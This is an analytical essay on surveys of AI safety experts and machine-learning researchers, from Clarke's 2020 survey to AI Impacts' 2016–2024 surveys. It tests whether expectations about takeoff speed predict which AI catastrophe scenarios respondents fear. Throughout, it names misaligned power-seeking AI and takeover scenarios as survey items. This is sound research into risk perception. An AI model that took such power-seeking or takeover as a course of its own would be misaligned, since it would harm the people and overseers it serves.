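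A low estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario doesn't show which part of it a respondent rejects. One person may expect a slow takeoff. Another may expect several systems to advance rapidly in the same few months, and a third may expect a fast takeoff that leaves a dictator in control of an obedient AI. All three would give the scenario a low estimate, though the second and third expect a fast takeoff.

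The survey took this combination from Bostrom's argument for a single dominant system. But to test the link, a survey would have to ask about the parts separately, or leave out "Superintelligence" and compare the remaining scenarios. For example, if people who expected a slow takeoff gave war twice as much weight as influence-seeking AIs, while people who expected a fast one weighted them equally, the definitions couldn't explain the difference. A commenter on the results was already developing a survey with takeoff as a separate dimension, in which people would rate fast, moderate and slow versions.

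Respondents may have understood the scenario differently. The authors later regretted naming it after Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios, though they thought this was the one most people remembered. Someone who had come to dislike the book in general might have reported a lower probability without reading the description closely. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, summarised the scenario as ending with "one (or a few)" superintelligent AIs, although the survey specified a single one. Respondents could also have interpreted "quickly" differently, with one taking it to mean a week and another five years.

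Clarke discussed this problem in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021). He suspected that even respondents who were happy with the categories differed about which details had to be true for a scenario to count. He warned that organisers can add up the answers without realising that people have answered different questions.

This happened even though Clarke and his colleagues had tested the questions in about ten calls, in which someone completed the survey while thinking aloud. The testers disagreed about whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. Several times the team made a change that one tester had suggested, only for the next to suggest reversing it. The final scenarios overlapped, and several respondents complained about this. Clarke later thought that the survey should have had more open-ended questions, and that he and his colleagues should have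 considered interviews instead.

### Weak correlations and missing answers

The survey didn't ask about takeoff speed, but if people's expectations about it strongly shaped their views of risk, the scenario weights should reflect that. People who expected a slow takeoff would tend to give less weight to "Superintelligence" and more to several of the alternatives, so the weights on those alternatives would tend to rise and fall together.

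Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked in a comment whether any of the scenarios were strongly correlated. Clarke posted the coefficients for each pair under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and concluded that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios".

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that a single belief, about takeoff or anything else, divides researchers into groups that worry about different sets of scenarios. The respondents' low confidence would have weakened any real correlation, and weights that have to add up to a fixed total tend to be slightly negatively correlated anyway.

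Another reason for caution, according to Clarke, is that respondents were told not to estimate the probability of any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. He said the correlations might have been stronger without this rule. For example, a governance researcher who had never paid much attention to influence-seeking AIs would have left that estimate blank. Without the rule, she might have given them 3% and war 40%, which is the kind of contrast that produces a correlation.

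The rule may have distorted the averages too. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke mentions that people who have thought about a scenario longer are likely to take it more seriously. So the averages for less familiar scenarios may come disproportionately from people who found them interesting enough to study. The published means are slight evidence of this. The three misalignment scenarios total 50%, war and misuse at least 30% and "other" 25%, which makes at least 105%. The means would total 100% if everyone had rated every scenario and divided exactly 100% among them. Blank answers could explain the excess, but so could overlap between scenarios.

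The overlap also makes it hard to infer from the weights how valuable different kinds of work are. One reader calculated from the results that improving cooperation would be only about half as important as solving the hard version of alignment. Clarke doubted that the numbers could support this, because he thought better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The reader replied that the misalignment scenarios didn't seem to overlap much with the other two. Both could be right, since two distinct catastrophes can have a common cause.

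### Governance researchers and technical researchers

The full paper was not released with the summary, but Alexander read it and reported that respondents were slightly more worried about the scenarios closest to their own field. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, and those in technical work worried more about alignment failures. He found the graphs hard to read but put the difference at something like 10% versus 15%.

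A difference of five percentage points is small in absolute terms, but it means one group gave a scenario about 50% more weight than the other did. Alexander was more surprised by how small the differences between scenarios were. He had expected people doing bad things with AI to rank above the more speculative scenarios, if only because humans might destroy themselves before the speculative technology arrived.

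The difference between fields offers another possible explanation for the predicted result. Suppose a later survey found that people who expect a slow takeoff give more weight to war. Governance researchers might both expect slower takeoffs and worry about war because of their training or their colleagues. An analyst would have to compare governance researchers with one another, and technical researchers with one another, before attributing the result to takeoff beliefs. In a survey of 75 people, each group would be quite small.

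Nobody outside the original team can do this with the 2020 answers, because the team promised respondents that only its three members would see the raw results. Clarke later found this restriction frustrating, because it would have helped to bring in a couple more people for the analysis. He also gave the team's failure to register its hypotheses in advance as a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of its conclusions.

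The survey also asked which arguments had motivated researchers to work on AI safety or governance, a question even closer to the story about the field's founders. Clarke and coauthors had planned to sort these arguments into "general" and "specific" ones, but some respondents disagreed with the distinction or misunderstood it, and the results supported no clear conclusions. Clarke came to think that people's motives are too idiosyncratic to sort neatly. If so, it will be hard to establish by survey how many people entered the field because they expected a fast takeoff.

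### Bensinger's 2021 survey

As of May 2023, AI Impacts knew of only two surveys specifically of AI safety and governance experts. Clarke and his colleagues ran one, and Bensinger ran the other in May 2021. Bensinger described his method in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), which he posted before the results so that readers could guess them. He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, and to some who had recently left OpenAI, and received 44 replies.

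The question about too little technical safety research had a median answer of 20% and a mean of about 30%. The question about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended had a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%.

The answers to these questions can't be used to divide the risk among scenarios, because the causes they ask about can overlap. The same catastrophe could happen both because a system misbehaved and because nobody had done the research that would have prevented it. One respondent answered 80% to one question and 95% to the other, which add up to more than 100%.

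Respondents' comments show the overlap more clearly. One person answered 26% to the question about research and 66% to the question about AI systems, partly because making a system safe might always make it less capable, in which case "competition will lead to doom". This answer about misalignment therefore included a structural worry. Another respondent thought that a massive technical effort might fix failures of coordination, so the question about technical research could include nuclear war and climate change.

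Bensinger published the anonymised answers, along with whether each person had done a lot of technical safety research, a lot of governance or strategy research, both or neither. The median answer to the question about systems not doing what people intended was 35% among the 26 people who ticked only technical research and 16.5% among the 10 who ticked only governance or strategy. MIRI employees gave unusually high numbers, but the technical median would still be 30% without those who named MIRI as their affiliation.

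This fits Alexander's account of the 2020 survey, but it concerns the level of risk, not the mix of risks. The strategists may have thought misalignment was a smaller part of the danger, or that AI was less dangerous overall. Ten people is also a very small group, and their answers ranged from 6% to 95%. Bensinger didn't ask about takeoff, so we can't use the public answers to link any of this to takeoff speed.

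His results also suggest that insiders can misjudge what their colleagues think. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems. In the closest comparison he could make, 11 of 19 people (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his prediction. The story that early safety researchers worried about misalignment because they expected a fast takeoff also rests largely on insiders' impressions of their colleagues' views.

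### How the questions and the setting affect the numbers

The two surveys' estimates are difficult to reconcile because the broader risk received the lower estimate. In 2020 the median respondent gave a 10% chance of *any* existential catastrophe due to AI, including from wars and misuse. Nine months later, Bensinger's median respondent gave a 30% chance that much of the future's value would be lost because AI systems didn't do what people intended.

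A co-author of the 2020 survey thought the gap probably had several causes, including the difference in definitions, random noise and Bensinger's position at MIRI. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked there, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Bensinger also pointed to the format. His survey let people write any probability, while the 2020 survey gave them a list of options, including fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. He thought this could have suggested to respondents that low answers were more normal.

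Social pressure may also have affected the answers. One person who took a survey of safety and strategy researchers in August 2020, apparently this one, later said they had felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities because doing so might make them or the community look weird. They gave them anyway, believing the survey was anonymous, but found it odd to put 65% on things they expected many reputable colleagues to put at only 10%. They had also noticed that they gave uncharacteristically low numbers when talking to people whom high numbers might put off.

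Bensinger thought similar pressures shaped what researchers said publicly, because they could call a danger unlikely but worth worrying about and still sound like sober scientists, but risked sounding like doomsday prophets if they called it likely. Another commenter doubted that this explained much. If embarrassment lowered public estimates, anonymous surveys should produce higher ones, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates than Bensinger's.

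Unease of this kind would mainly lower people's estimates of the total risk, but it could also change the shares they gave to each scenario if some scenarios are more embarrassing than others. A war between states is easier to bring up than a single hostile machine that takes over the world. If respondents toned down their answers for that reason, the 2020 survey would understate how much weight they actually gave to "Superintelligence", and some of the 69% may have become more embarrassed by the scenario without finding it much less likely.

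## A survey that rated takeoff speeds and power distributions side by side

One scenario in the 2020 survey included takeoff speed. Two years later, Kilian and colleagues at the US National Intelligence University asked people to rate the components of such scenarios separately, including takeoff speed, the spread of advanced AI among developers, and the most dangerous type of risk. They released a preprint in November 2022 and published the results in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

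The researchers wanted to build a set of possible futures for planners, not to find out which beliefs go together. Their method, general morphological analysis, breaks a problem into dimensions, lists a few possible states for each, and combines the states into scenarios. They used 14 dimensions, each with three or four states, which they called conditions, for a total of 47. Picking one condition from each dimension gives more than 15 million combinations.

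### Who answered, and what they rated

Kilian and colleagues looked for respondents at universities with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams and organisations that study existential risk. They also approached machine-learning researchers and risk analysts, and recruited through AI alignment forums and a Stanford conference on existential risk. The survey was anonymous, and the only check on expertise was two questions about it at the end. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample.

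The researchers who ran the survey received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, meaning how each condition would affect society and security if it came about. They thought fewer people finished the impact questions because these required more speculation. Respondents could fill in a short form on likelihood alone or impact alone, so some of the 42 may not be among the 79.

The table gives the four takeoff conditions as the likelihood form worded them, with the average scores. A higher impact score means more disruption.

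| Option on the form | Fuller description | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow (incremental, decades or longer)" | The status quo, with little or no self-improvement | 33% | 0.20 |
| "Moderate (uncontrolled/unexpected - months/years)" | Significant change that society finds hard to absorb, with moderate self-improvement | 55% | 0.60 |
| "Moderate (controlled/competitive - months/years)" | Significant change that developers control and pursue for competition, labelled "multipolar", with moderate self-improvement | 55% | 0.50 |
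| "Fast takeoff (hours/weeks)" | The standard sudden takeoff, with a powerful feedback loop of self-improvement | 45% | 0.88 |

The two moderate options have the same speed but differ in whether anyone expects the change, whether anyone controls it and whether rivals are competing over it. People who rate the competitive option highly should also tend to rate a multipolar distribution of AI highly, partly because the description of the competitive option includes the word "multipolar".

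"Slow" also means something different here than in most arguments about takeoff. Christiano's slow takeoff is far faster than the Industrial Revolution, so he would have had to choose a moderate option. The slow option was for people who expected decades of incremental progress, and the paper's definition adds a possible "AI winter", a period of little funding or progress. Respondents also had to assume that AI could reach radically transformative abilities this century and improve itself. It is therefore not surprising that slow takeoff came last, and this doesn't show that respondents rejected slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

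The percentages are less precise than they look, because people ticked one of five boxes from "very likely" to "very unlikely" and the form gave two different sets of percentage ranges for them. "Likely" meant 60–80% in the introduction and 61–90% further down. The averages for fast takeoff and for both kinds of moderate takeoff all fall in the "even chance" band.

Respondents rated how plausible each condition was, so the scores are not shares of a total. The form warned them that many conditions overlapped. The four takeoff likelihoods add up to 188%, even though a takeoff that lasts days can't also last decades. If we scale the four scores down to total 100%, fast takeoff gets about 24% and the two moderate options together get about 59%, but respondents did not give those figures themselves.

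### What respondents expected and what worried them

Respondents rated a multipolar distribution of AI, in which leading companies in several countries keep pace with one another, as the most likely, with a score of 66%. A decentralised distribution, with powerful AI widely available through open-source networks, scored 49%, and a centralised one, with the system confined to a single laboratory or government programme, scored 38%.

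Centralised AI had the highest impact score, at 0.75, compared with 0.56 for multipolar AI and 0.40 for decentralised AI. So the people who answered the impact questions thought, on average, that fast takeoffs and concentrated power would be more disruptive than slower takeoffs and dispersed power. This fits the view that a slower takeoff would be safer overall, but it concerns the level of risk rather than the mix of risks.

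Failures of alignment scored high for both likelihood and impact. Kilian and colleagues report that goal alignment and failures generally scored 74% for likelihood and 0.70 for impact, while influence-seeking scored 65% and 0.84. Structural risk scored above 60% for likelihood. Kilian and colleagues also built four futures from the ratings, and misuse is the main danger in the mildest one.

But these numbers come from two separate questions, so they don't rank influence-seeking against the other risks. Misuse, failures and structural risk were the options in a question about which class of risk would be most prevalent and dangerous. Influence-seeking was an option in a question about which alignment problem would be most prominent. A respondent could call it "very likely" to be the most prominent alignment problem and still think that misuse was the greater danger.

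Another problem was that the description of the misuse option assumed from the start that alignment was under control. Someone who was very worried about terrorists using AI, but thought alignment would never be solved, could reasonably have called this option unlikely. So if people who expected a fast takeoff rated misuse lower, pessimism about alignment could be the reason.

Kilian and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the results show more uncertainty about the scenario with one powerful AI agent, confidence in environments with many agents, and more concern about alignment failures and influence-seeking. The first conclusion rests on the middling scores for fast takeoff and the low scores for centralised AI. The second rests on the scores of 66% for both multipolar distribution and an "AI ecology", in which many interacting systems develop together. By comparison, a single human-level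 system that could improve itself scored 51%.

The authors ran their survey only once, so "more" means more than in earlier surveys and more than they had expected. The comparison with earlier surveys is fairly loose because those surveys asked different people different questions.

Still, the averages don't fit the simplest version of the prediction well. Respondents leaned, on the whole, towards moderate takeoff speeds and power spread among several developers, yet they gave alignment failures some of the highest scores in the survey. A similar pattern appeared in 2020, when most of the weight on misalignment went to scenarios with several systems. But averages don't show whether the respondents who expected a slower takeoff were the ones most worried about alignment.

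### Correlations between what?

The paper reports some very high correlations, including one of 0.96 between "transition" (the takeoff dimension) and "technical risk" (the dimension that includes influence-seeking). At first sight this looks like the link between takeoff beliefs and risk that nobody else had measured.

To calculate these figures, Kilian and colleagues first averaged the conditions in each dimension. For takeoff, this removes the information about speed. Suppose one person gives slow takeoff 10%, both moderate options 50% and fast takeoff 90%, and another swaps the figures for slow and fast. They disagree about speed, but both have an average of 50%. A high average on this dimension means only that someone thought takeoffs of all kinds were plausible. It might correlate with a high average for technical risk just because some people tick "likely" more often than others.

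Even that habit would hardly produce a correlation of 0.96 in answers this noisy, let alone the 0.994 the paper reports between technical risk and the dominant class of risk. The paper doesn't specify what the data points were, but one of its charts groups the answers into bins of ten and plots each bin's average. If the correlations used the same bins, the 79 likelihood surveys would supply about eight points and the 42 impact surveys about four. With so few points, very high correlations can easily arise by chance.

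The paper also reports correlations between individual conditions, which at least treat each takeoff speed separately. For example, fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with human-level AI taking more than 40 years. The paper then treats the conditions as a network, in which an algorithm found two groups of closely connected conditions. One contained fast takeoff, centralised AI, influence-seeking, an arms race, weak governance and falling safety standards. The other contained multipolar and decentralised AI, international cooperation, strong governance and timelines of more than 40 years.

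This only partly supports the prediction. Influence-seeking is grouped with fast takeoff, as predicted, but so is the arms race, which is a structural danger. The grouping seems to separate bad futures from good ones as much as fast takeoff from slow. And because the paper doesn't specify what its data points are, we can't tell whether the same people rated fast takeoff and influence-seeking highly.

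### Why two high averages need not go together

To build scenarios, Kilian and colleagues combined the conditions in pairs and averaged their scores. Human-level AI scored 51% for likelihood and competitive takeoff 55%, so the pair scored 53%. This score is for sorting scenarios. It can't be the probability that both conditions happen, because that could be no higher than 51%, the lower of the two. Kilian and colleagues had also told respondents on the form that the project was "not about prediction or forecast".

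The score for a pair also doesn't depend on whether the same people rated both conditions highly. Moderate uncontrolled takeoff scored 55% and multipolar distribution 66%, so the pair scores their average, 60.5%. Ten people could have produced those two scores if five rated moderate takeoff at 80% and five at 30%, while six rated multipolar distribution at 90% and four at 30%. The pair would score 60.5% no matter how many of them gave both conditions the higher rating.

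If beliefs about takeoff speed and power distribution are unrelated, three of the six people who gave multipolar 90% will be among those who find moderate takeoff likely, and three among those who don't. The average multipolar rating is then 66% in both groups. But the same twenty ratings could be matched up differently.

| How the ratings match up | Average for multipolar among the five who gave moderate takeoff 80% | Average for multipolar among the five who gave it 30% | Score for the pair |
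|---|---|---|---|
| People who expect one tend to expect the other | 90% | 42% | 60.5% |
| No link | 66% | 66% | 60.5% |
| People who expect one tend to doubt the other | 42% | 90% | 60.5% |

### Four futures that resemble the prediction

The authors removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, which left 1,120. They used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar likelihood and impact scores, then turned the groups into four futures.

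| Future | Takeoff | Distribution of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow | Decentralised | Misuse, especially cyber-attacks |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate | Multipolar | Structural risk |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected | Spread across a network of systems | Misaligned goals and runaway networks |
| Emergence | Fast | Centralised | Influence-seeking, system failures and hidden misalignment |

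A reader could easily take this table as confirming the prediction, since the main danger is misuse in the slow future, structural risk in the moderate multipolar one, and misaligned AI seeking power in the fast one.

The grouping doesn't show that respondents connected fast takeoff with influence-seeking. Both had among the highest impact scores, 0.88 and 0.84 respectively, so an algorithm that sorts by score will tend to put them together. The authors then wrote a story for each future, drawing on existing ideas about AI. The story for Shadow Intelligent Networks uses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services instead of one general agent.

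An analyst could still use the individual answers to test for a link between takeoff speed and type of risk, because the likelihood form covered takeoff, distribution of power and the main class of risk. The analyst could subtract each person's rating for slow takeoff from their rating for fast takeoff, then check whether the result rises with their rating for alignment failure minus their rating for structural risk. Using differences would largely cancel out any tendency to give high or low ratings throughout. The test would leave out misuse, whose wording assumes that alignment is under control, and with at most 79 people it could reliably detect only a fairly strong link.

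## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

Kilian and colleagues had answers from at most 79 people. Many more people have answered questions about takeoff in surveys of machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts has run the largest series of these surveys, but respondents to an earlier poll had already answered questions about both takeoff and its consequences.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll of four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Respondents estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of human-level AI. The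 median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The most-cited authors gave lower medians, 5% and 50%.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance that the long-run result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. According to Astral Codex Ten's figures, the technical researchers gave a much lower chance of an existential catastrophe than the other respondents did. The most-cited authors expected a slower takeoff than the full sample.

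That comparison, though, is between groups that had different reasons for being in the poll. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences as committed to the view that AI research should return to that goal. They may well expect both more good and more harm from human-level AI.

### Three questions about what follows human-level AI

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, with almost identical questions each time. For the 2023 edition, it emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and offered each a $50 reward. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

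The surveys had three takeoff questions, all about what happens once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent who reached this part of the survey got only one of the three.

The first question was about the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that once AI systems do "nearly all research and development", a feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. Respondents chose one of five ranges for the probability that this argument was "broadly correct".

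The second question was how likely global technological improvement was to "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence, within two years of human-level AI and within thirty. The third question covered the same two periods but was about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", which could mean much more capable or much cheaper.

The table gives the medians that Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with the number of answers in brackets.

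| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

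The third question closely resembles Müller and Bostrom's, and the two-year median is the same as theirs.

The median researcher expects a slow takeoff, if a fast one means days or weeks. But someone who gives a dramatic speed-up a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty may expect it in year five or year twenty-five, and those outcomes would be very different. Christiano's slow takeoff would fall well within the thirty years.

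Respondents also disagreed a good deal, which the medians don't show. Of the 299 people who judged the explosion argument in 2023, 29% thought it more likely right than wrong, 24% chose the middle range, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The prediction is about how people on different sides of this disagreement see the risks.

### Worry rose while takeoff expectations stayed the same

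Only one of the five takeoff medians changed between 2016 and 2023, but other opinions changed much more. The forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047, and nearly all of that shift came after the 2022 survey. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

Grace and colleagues report that researchers also rated misalignment as a more important, more urgent and harder problem in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. All three surveys described the problem using a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which says advanced AI could be dangerous because a system given a goal that leaves out something people care about may sacrifice that thing to achieve the goal.

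Concern about misalignment rose among machine-learning researchers while the median researcher's expectations about takeoff hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that concern depends mainly on expecting a fast takeoff. Something else must explain most of the rise, perhaps the arrival of systems like ChatGPT or more exposure to the arguments. The two beliefs could still be linked, because researchers who expect a fast takeoff could have been more worried than others in every year while everyone's worry rose.

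The takeoff answers may also be less stable than the medians suggest. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, argues that if machines can do everything better than people, technological progress should obviously speed up tenfold, and that many respondents can't have been thinking clearly.

Other evidence also suggests that respondents pictured human-level AI inconsistently. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. In the 2023 survey, the forecast year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what accounts for it.

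All three takeoff questions measure from the arrival of human-level AI, so the answers depend on what respondents take that to mean. Suppose one respondent imagines machines that can replace every scientist and engineer, while another imagines machines that do well on each task separately but leave most jobs to people for decades. The second could give a low chance of rapid acceleration and still agree with the first about how fast progress would be once machines had taken over research. If many respondents differ like this, their answers are a poor measure of how fast a takeoff they expect, and any real link between that expectation and their worries will look weaker than it is.

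### Eleven scenarios and how much they worried people

In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". The table ranks the scenarios by how many respondents chose "extreme" and gives the nearest family of risk for each. The percentages are the shares of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site about the fourth survey. A dash means Portfolio gives no figure.

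| Scenario | Nearest family | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | Misuse | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | Misuse or misalignment | 79% | 77% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | AI-enabled human takeover | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | Structural risk | 71% | 69–72% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | Misuse | 73% | 69–72% |
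| Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse | None | Over a third | — |
| A powerful AI whose goals are not set right causes a catastrophe | Misalignment | Over a third | 43–46% |
| People spend less time with one another and more with AI | Structural risk | Over a third | — |
| Automation leaves most people economically powerless | Structural risk | Over a third | — |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | Misalignment | Over a third | 43–46% |
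| Automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | Structural risk | Over a third | — |

The "over a third" entries come from AI Impacts' statement that each scenario was a substantial or extreme concern for at least a third of respondents. More than half of respondents gave one of the top two ratings to only six of the eleven scenarios, and the five with exact figures account for most of those six. So at least one of the two misalignment scenarios, and possibly both, fell short of half in 2023, and both did in 2024.

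On average, machine-learning researchers doubted a very fast takeoff and worried less about misalignment than about deepfakes, dictators and engineered viruses. This closely matches the prediction that doubts about fast takeoff shift concern from sudden misalignment towards slower and more structural dangers, but two scenarios near the bottom of the list don't fit. If the prediction were right, both should have ranked higher. One, in which automation leaves most people economically powerless, is a textbook structural risk, but it had fewer "extreme" ratings than the catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI. The other is a misalignment scenario in which systems with the wrong goals gradually take decisions away from people. It doesn't require a jump in capability, but it ranked tenth.

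A simpler explanation is that respondents worried most about harms they could already see. Deepfakes, inequality and government surveillance all existed in October 2023. Grace and colleagues also point out that the ratings mix likelihood with severity. Someone who is certain that deepfakes will spread and thinks a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone could reasonably give either one the higher rating.

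Other answers in the same survey make it harder to conclude that these researchers dismissed misalignment. When asked about Russell's argument, 54% said it described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI. But only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, so many apparently thought it was serious but could wait.

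Respondents were also less sure about one part of the classic scenario, that AI systems would take actions to attain power. They judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and this was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

### How many people answered both kinds of question

In 2023, 299 people judged the explosion argument, and 1,345 of the 2,778 respondents (48%) rated the scenarios. If the survey software assigned the two questions independently, the expected number who answered both, and whose answers could therefore test the prediction, is

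299 × 1,345 ÷ 2,778 ≈ 145.

AI Impacts published a diagram of the paths through the survey and explained that respondents randomly received one question or group of questions at each stage. The assignments at different stages were uncorrelated, apart from the format of the questions about dates and some optional requests for written answers. Uncorrelated assignment supports the estimate, as long as the takeoff and scenario questions came at different stages. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 130 to 160.

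If these 145 people were typical of the 299, about 42 thought the intelligence explosion argument was likely to be right, 35 chose the middle range and 68 thought it was unlikely. Comparing groups this small could reveal only a fairly large difference in concern.

An analyst could get a larger sample by using all three takeoff questions. About 880 different people answered one of them, and about 425 of those people should also have rated the scenarios. The questions measure different things, so the analyst would have to test each one separately and then combine the results. A link between expecting rapid change and worrying more about misalignment would be more convincing if it appeared for all three questions than for only one.

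Anyone can do this without permission, because AI Impacts publishes the full set of anonymised answers. In December 2024 it also published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, along with the code. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also uses individual answers, but to combine people's scattered forecasts into a single curve for the arrival of human-level AI. The main text of the journal article by Grace and colleagues presents takeoff, the scenarios and the probability of extinction in separate sections and doesn't compare one person's answers across them.

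### What a fair comparison would require

Some people are more worried than others about everything, so an analyst should measure each person's concern about misalignment against that person's own average.

Suppose the four ratings count as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Carla expects an explosion, rates the misaligned-AI catastrophe 3 and averages 2.5 over all eleven scenarios. Dev doubts the explosion argument, rates the catastrophe 2 and averages 1. Carla is more worried about misalignment in absolute terms, but her rating for it is only half a point above her average, while Dev's is a full point above average. Dev therefore gives misalignment more *relative* weight, which is the opposite of the prediction.

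Even this measure is limited because respondents could only rate scenarios for the next thirty years. For people answering in October 2023, that period ends in 2053, only six years after 2047, the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of human-level AI at 50%. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2047 and then twenty years of gradual improvement doesn't expect vastly superhuman systems until 2067. She might give the misaligned-AI scenarios a low rating because she expects any catastrophe to come after 2053. Someone who also expects human-level AI in 2047 but thinks takeoff will last a year would expect vastly superhuman systems in 2048, well inside the period.

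If people who expected a slower takeoff were less concerned about misalignment, the thirty-year limit could be part of the reason. An analyst could partly correct for this by comparing people with similar timelines. But only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents forecast a date for human-level AI in the version of the question about tasks. If that version was also assigned independently, about 90 of the 145 would have given a date.

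### Takeoff and the probability of extinction

The data are better for the level of risk. AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents estimated the chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run impact, such as human extinction. So about 290 of the 299 people who judged the explosion argument should have given an estimate too. Including the people who answered the other two takeoff questions raises the number to about 850.

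That would be enough to check whether people who expect a slower takeoff are less worried overall, but not whether they worry about different things, because the question doesn't specify what causes the bad outcome. A respondent who says 10% may be thinking of a misaligned system, a war or a permanent dictatorship.

Two questions seem as if they might separate the causes. A random group of 1,321 people estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group of 661 estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Dividing the second estimate by the first should give the share of the risk that comes from loss of control.

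The means were 16.2% for AI advances in general and 19.4% for loss of control, so loss of control's share of the total risk comes out at 120%. This is impossible, since any catastrophe caused by failing to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances. The medians, 5% and 10%, have the same problem, and so did the answers in 2022. Naming a specific route to disaster seems to have made disaster easier to imagine. This is a general risk in surveys about scenarios, since respondents may give more weight to the ones described more vividly.

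AI Impacts lists uncertainty about which outcomes respondents have in mind as one of the survey's most serious limitations. The question combines "human extinction" and "permanent and severe disempowerment" into one number, but the two phrases may bring different causes to mind, and some respondents wrote about risks other than extinction when given the chance. A person who expects a slow takeoff might find a gradual loss of power much more plausible than sudden extinction.

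### The critics and AI Impacts' replies

When the 2023 results appeared, many headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* challenged that message. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, published a long reply to critics in general.

According to AI Impacts, the questions about extinction got few answers because of the random assignment, not because most respondents skipped them, as some critics thought. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

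Others suspected that people already worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about that impact little or very little, the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%. In response to the suspicion that AI Impacts might shape its results to please funders, Grace said that money for this kind of work had been easy to find and that much of it went to paying respondents so that a broad range of people would answer.

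These replies are fairly convincing about the 5% median. They matter somewhat less for the link between takeoff expectations and worry about risk, because a sample can have the wrong average and still show roughly the right relationship. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond whatever they thought about takeoff, the survey would overstate average worry, but those expecting a fast takeoff would still look more worried than those expecting a slow one if that were true of researchers in general. The relationship would be distorted if combinations of beliefs affected who responded, for example if researchers who were both worried and expecting an intelligence explosion were especially keen to take part.

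Another objection is that people who write "5%" may mean something far smaller. A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found that people who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave estimates of extinction risk nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts doubts that this explains the survey's results, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1. Grace accepts, however, that the forecasts are rough and depend on the wording of the question.

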